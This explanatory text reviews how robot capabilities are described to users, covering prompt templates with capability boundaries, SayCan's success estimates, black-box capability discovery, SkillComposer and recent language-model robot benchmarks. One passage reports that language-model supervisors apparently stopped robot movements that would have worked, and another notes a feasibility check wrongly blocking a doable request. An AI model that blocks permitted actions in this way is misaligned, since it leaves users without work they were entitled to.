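In *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) looked at the prompts from ten recent studies of talking robots, including Pepper, Nao and Furhat. Nine gave the robot an identity and six gave it a task. None described the robot's body or the limits of its abilities, and none had the robot tell people that a language model was generating its words. They chose these studies as examples rather than as a full survey, so some other prompts may well state limits.

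They propose a template with eight parts:

- **Identity:** the robot's personality and social role.
- **Capability boundary:** what it can sense, what its body allows, and limits on its memory, movement and internet access.
- **Transparency:** how it tells people that it is artificial and what its limits are.
- **Task:** what the conversation is for.
- **Expectations and failure:** what to do when it is unsure, lacks information or loses the thread.
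- **Privacy:** what it may record, keep and use.
- **User adaptation:** how to adjust to someone's age, language or cognitive ability.
- **Ethical red lines:** what it must never say.

The capability boundary and the failure instructions matter most for preventing impossible requests. For a robot without arms, they might read: "You cannot pick anything up. If someone asks you to, say that you can't and suggest asking a member of staff."

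Ashok and colleagues published sample prompts and a demonstration, but they haven't tested the template on users. Their evidence comes from a workshop where 27 experts discussed robot personas in three groups. Each group answered the questionnaire jointly, giving only three sets of answers. The experts worried about invented abilities and deception, which is a good reason to put limits in a prompt but doesn't show that a model will stay within them. In Robo-Blocks, GPT-4o had a list of the available blocks and still suggested one that didn't exist.

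Researchers could run a simple test by giving the same robot 50 requests, half of them impossible, first with the capability boundary in its prompt and then without it. They would count how often the robot promised something it couldn't do and how often it refused something it could.

A description of the robot's body also matters when the model moves the robot. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes simulated tests in which researchers removed some of the information given to a model. Without a description of the gripper's shape and how it makes contact, the model kept trying hand positions without finding a good one. In another test, a model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until somebody told it to use the handles.

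### Data sheets and lists of primitives

Whoever writes the prompt still has to find out the robot's limits. A data sheet is a good source for fixed hardware facts, such as how far an arm reaches. But it describes a new robot, not one with a worn gripper, and it may list sensors that the installed software never uses. For example, Robo-Blocks left out Misty's face recognition.

A programmer's list of primitives avoids that mistake because it contains only actions that the software can call. It can still lead people to overestimate the robot, since "grasp" suggests that the robot can grasp whatever is in front of it. It can also lead them to underestimate the robot, because it doesn't show what a planner can achieve by combining primitives, as Baxter's did when it swapped two blocks.

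### SayCan's estimate of what will work

A robot can also estimate for itself whether an action will work. An influential early example is SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built for a one-armed robot in an office kitchen and described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. They had noticed that a language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help a robot that can't operate one.

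SayCan doesn't let the language model write freely. The model has to choose from the robot's list of skills, such as "find a sponge", and it scores how likely each one is to be the right next step. The software then multiplies this score by the skill's estimated chance of success:

*p*(progress | *i*, *s*, *ℓ*) ∝ *p*(*ℓ* | *i*) × *p*(success | *s*, *ℓ*)

Here *i* is the user's instruction, *s* is the current state of the robot and the room, and *ℓ* is the description of the skill. The rule assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

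The chance of success comes from a value function, which predicts the reward a skill will earn from a given starting point. During training, a success earned 1 and a failure 0, so the average reward equaled the success rate.

Suppose someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The robot can see an apple but no sponge. With made-up numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
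|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

The language model alone would give the highest score to picking up a sponge that isn't there, while the value function alone would favor the apple. Their combined scores favor finding a sponge. Once the robot has found one, the software adds that step to the text and scores every skill again. The chance of picking up the sponge is now much higher, so the software selects that skill.

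Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Its plans were correct 84% of the time with the value function and 67% without it. The improvement was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, such as putting a Coke on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned seven of these correctly with the value function and two without it.

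The robot carried out only 74% of the 101 instructions, and 60% in a real kitchen. The gap between planning and execution was much wider when the researchers added skills for using drawers. SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them, and reading the plans would not have warned a user about the failures.

Such estimates can be wrong. SayCan's value functions caused 35% of its errors. They were always trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, even for skills the robot had learned by imitation, so an estimate could describe a different controller from the one that moved the arm.

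SayCan also estimates the chance of success one step at a time. If a task takes five steps and each has an independent 90% chance of success, the whole task will succeed only about 59% of the time. A user who sees "90%" beside every step could easily expect the whole task to succeed more often than that.

The rule also only ranks options. If someone asks the robot to clean the windows and it has no suitable skill, one of its skills (or the option to stop) will still get the highest score. To warn the user that the robot can't do the task, designers would have to set a minimum score and check that skills above it succeed often enough.

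### From value functions to supervising models

SayCan could miss a failed step because its only feedback came from its value functions. Ahn and colleagues describe a follow-up by Huang and others that added reports from success detectors, descriptions of the scene and comments from people.

Newer language models can do some of the judging themselves. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, language models supervised a policy, a trained program that turned camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Newer models were better at recognising when a movement the policy proposed would fail.

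However, the policy did better overall without a supervisor. The supervising models presumably stopped some movements that would have worked, the same mistake users make when they underestimate a robot. The strongest models helped with tasks that the policy couldn't do alone, so a designer might do best to use a supervisor only for those.

### Finding a robot's abilities by testing it

A data sheet and a list of primitives depend on what people believe about the robot, and a self-estimate depends on how the robot learned. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) instead describes a way to work out what a system can do by giving it tasks. The method treats the system as a black box, observing what it does without access to how it decides.

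The method needs a simulator and a vocabulary of properties that users understand. The researchers tried it on computer-controlled characters in simple games, including one where a hero must defeat a monster and escape with a key. It works as follows:

1. Software gives the character random tasks and records what happens.
2. It translates each moment into the users' vocabulary, for example "the monster is alive" or "the player is next to the monster".
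3. It treats each change as a possible capability. If "the monster is alive" became false, the character can apparently defeat a monster.
4. For each property, it considers whether the property must be true before the action, must be false, or doesn't matter. It does the same for the effects.
5. It finds a situation in which two of these possibilities predict different results, has the character try it, and discards whichever possibility was wrong.

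Suppose the software hasn't yet determined whether the monster has to be alive beforehand. It places a live monster next to the hero and has the hero try to reach a state without the monster. If the hero succeeds, the software can rule out that the monster must be dead beforehand. The finished description states that when a live monster is in the next cell, the hero can defeat it, leaving its cell empty.

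Testing one property at a time saves an enormous amount of work. With three capabilities and five properties, each of which could appear among the conditions or the effects, there are 30 decisions to make. Each has three possible answers, giving 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible descriptions. But two successful tests are enough to settle each decision, so 60 well-chosen tests could find the right description. (A real vocabulary needs more, because a property such as "the robot is at" can apply to either end of a journey.)

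### What people did with the descriptions

Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people online and analysed the answers of 84. One group read descriptions of six capabilities, and the other read what each key on the keyboard did. Everyone then saw five pairs of pictures and picked a sequence of actions that would get from the first picture to the second. The group that read about capabilities answered all five questions faster and got more of them right.

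People had to find a workable plan, so the study tested more than their opinions. But it compared broad descriptions with very detailed ones, so it can't show how much either helped compared with no description. The answer choices also differed, and people in the keyboard group had to read strings of a dozen or more keystrokes, which may explain much of the extra time.

The names of capabilities caused some trouble. Participants chose a short phrase to summarise each description, and the survey used that phrase in later questions. Seven of the 43 people who read about picking up the key chose "Break Key". A description can state conditions and effects accurately and still mislead a user who remembers only the capability's name.

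### Adding probabilities, and what tests can miss

Unlike the game characters, a robot can get different results from the same action. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, therefore added probabilities to the descriptions. Their example is a café robot's "pick-item" capability, which requires an empty arm, a charged battery, and the robot and the item to be in the same place. Under these conditions, the robot picks up the item 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time, and does nothing the other 10%.

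This would make a good entry in a capability list because it shows the user what to check first and what may go wrong. The software learns the percentages by counting results over repeated runs. In a test with a simulated Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, the learned description closely matched the robot's behaviour in the simulator.

The method has to start from the names of the capabilities, so it can't discover one that nobody has named. In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) aim to learn the capabilities themselves as well as their conditions, outcomes and probabilities, including for foundation models.

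Tests can still produce a false list. If the vocabulary has no word for "wet", software can't write that the robot drops wet cups, however often this happens in the tests. The drops would only lower the success rate for cups in general. A list built from simulated tests will also repeat any mistakes in the simulation.

### When the robot changes

Even an accurate capability list can go out of date if the robot gains new skills. *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) describes a system that lets people program a simulated robot in ordinary language and adds new skills as they use it. The system starts with five primitives: getting information, moving to an object, moving to a position, grasping and releasing.

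One language model writes a program from the user's request, and another checks whether the program does what the user asked. Ordinary software then rejects any function that doesn't exist. After the simulated robot runs the program, SkillComposer looks for sequences that recur across the accepted programs. It saves these as new skills, such as "hand_object_to_user" and "place_object_on_plate", and a language model names and describes them.

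SkillComposer recomputes its set of skills after every accepted request, so a printed list could be wrong within minutes. But the robot's physical abilities stay the same, because the new skills are only shortcuts that the software turns back into primitives before the robot moves. A designer could keep a fixed description of the five primitives and their limits, and have the software generate the rest of the list from the current skills.

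The generated names would need checking. The name "hand_object_to_user" suggests a handover, but if the program consists only of grasping, moving and releasing, nothing checks that the user has hold of the object. The system also accepts a program before running it, so a sequence that fails in the simulator could still become a skill.

The checking model improved success much more than the new skills did in tests with 20 requests in each of two simulated scenes. The skills mainly made programs shorter, and they may have lowered the success rate. On spatial requests, such as moving one object to the left of another, the success rate was 76% with the checker alone and 40% with the checker and the new skills.

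Twelve novices also tried SkillComposer and a simpler system that had neither the checker nor the new skills. Eleven preferred SkillComposer, and they needed fewer prompts with it. For rearranging objects, 11 of the 12 succeeded with SkillComposer and six with the simpler system. For feeding a simulated person, eight succeeded with SkillComposer and nine with the simpler system. Woods and Seifi didn't test whether people knew which skills the robot had gained.

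### Noticing that an ability has gone

A robot can also lose abilities, and this is harder to notice. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, give the example of a rover that could collect a rock sample with its battery half full but needs a full battery after an update. Someone who watches it work will still see it collect samples with a full battery, and may never see it try and fail with a half-full one.

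Their solution is to look for detours. If the old description says that the rover can reach a result in three steps and it now takes five, one of the original steps has probably stopped working. The software then tests only the parts of the description that seem to have changed. (This works only if the rover always chooses the shortest plan it can.)

In an experiment based on a rover, with half of the description out of date, this method took an average of 61 tests, compared with 316 for a method that started from scratch. However, the shorter method could miss changes that left no sign in the few actions it had observed, whereas starting from scratch always produced a correct description in the end. The shorter method makes sense for a small update, but not for one that replaces the whole control system.

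A new language model can make a robot's capability list out of date. When Berman and colleagues had models steer a simulated four-legged robot, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than the previous version at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn. But its score for getting past walls it couldn't see fell from 15% to 3%. An owner who installed the newer model would have to revise the list to show that the robot had become better at the first task and worse at the second.

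### A list for a robot that will attempt anything

A fixed set of robot skills can be listed, but a general language model will attempt almost any request. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which such models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

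A user can't tell from that total what to expect on any one task. The model might have succeeded almost every time at six tasks and almost never at the other four, or about six times in ten at all of them. A list of the six good tasks would be very useful in the first case, but in the second no task would be reliable.

The figure also applies only to one robot and one set of tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the same model succeeded 41.2% of the time on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, in tests by the robotics company XDOF. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that it scored 79 in a separate test with physical arms. The tasks differed, so the robots' bodies can't explain the whole gap. But when Berman and colleagues gave the same models different bodies and control methods, these choices affected the scores as much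 as the choice of model did. A buyer can therefore learn very little about what a robot can do from the name of its model.

Such results also go out of date quickly. Two months earlier, the previous version of the model had succeeded 19.6% of the time in XDOF's tests. GPT-6.2 Astra then unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done before in 143 valid attempts. A list with the entry "cannot unfold clothes" would have been right in September and wrong in November. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that the share of benchmark tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. More than half of the tasks were still below that level, so a user could easily go wrong by assuming that robots can now do everything or that they are still as limited as they were in the summer.

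Even a limit that sounds permanent may not be. One of XDOF's tasks is to fetch a soft toy that is too far away by pulling the towel under it. "The arm reaches 50 cm" could be true of the arm, but a user would be wrong to conclude that the robot can't fetch the toy. A feasibility check like X-OOHRI's would wrongly block the request.

A list for such a robot should therefore separate facts about the body from results on tasks. The facts would cover what the robot can sense, how far its hand reaches and how much it can lift. Each result would need the model version, along with the date and number of attempts, as in "Puts a mug on a shelf: 24 of 30 attempts, November 2026".

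A manufacturer could realistically keep the results current by rerunning the tests before it releases each new version of its software. XDOF runs each of its 16 tasks 30 times, and with six robot stations it can finish all 480 trials in a day.

An owner will eventually ask for a task outside the sixteen tested, and the only figure available will be the robot's own estimate of its chance of success. The same 480 trials could show whether to trust such estimates if the robot gave one before each trial. If it gave 80% in 50 of the trials, it should succeed in about 40 of them. If it succeeded in only 25, the company could correct the estimates before showing them to anyone, but it would still need to check the corrected estimates on tasks it had not used for the correction.
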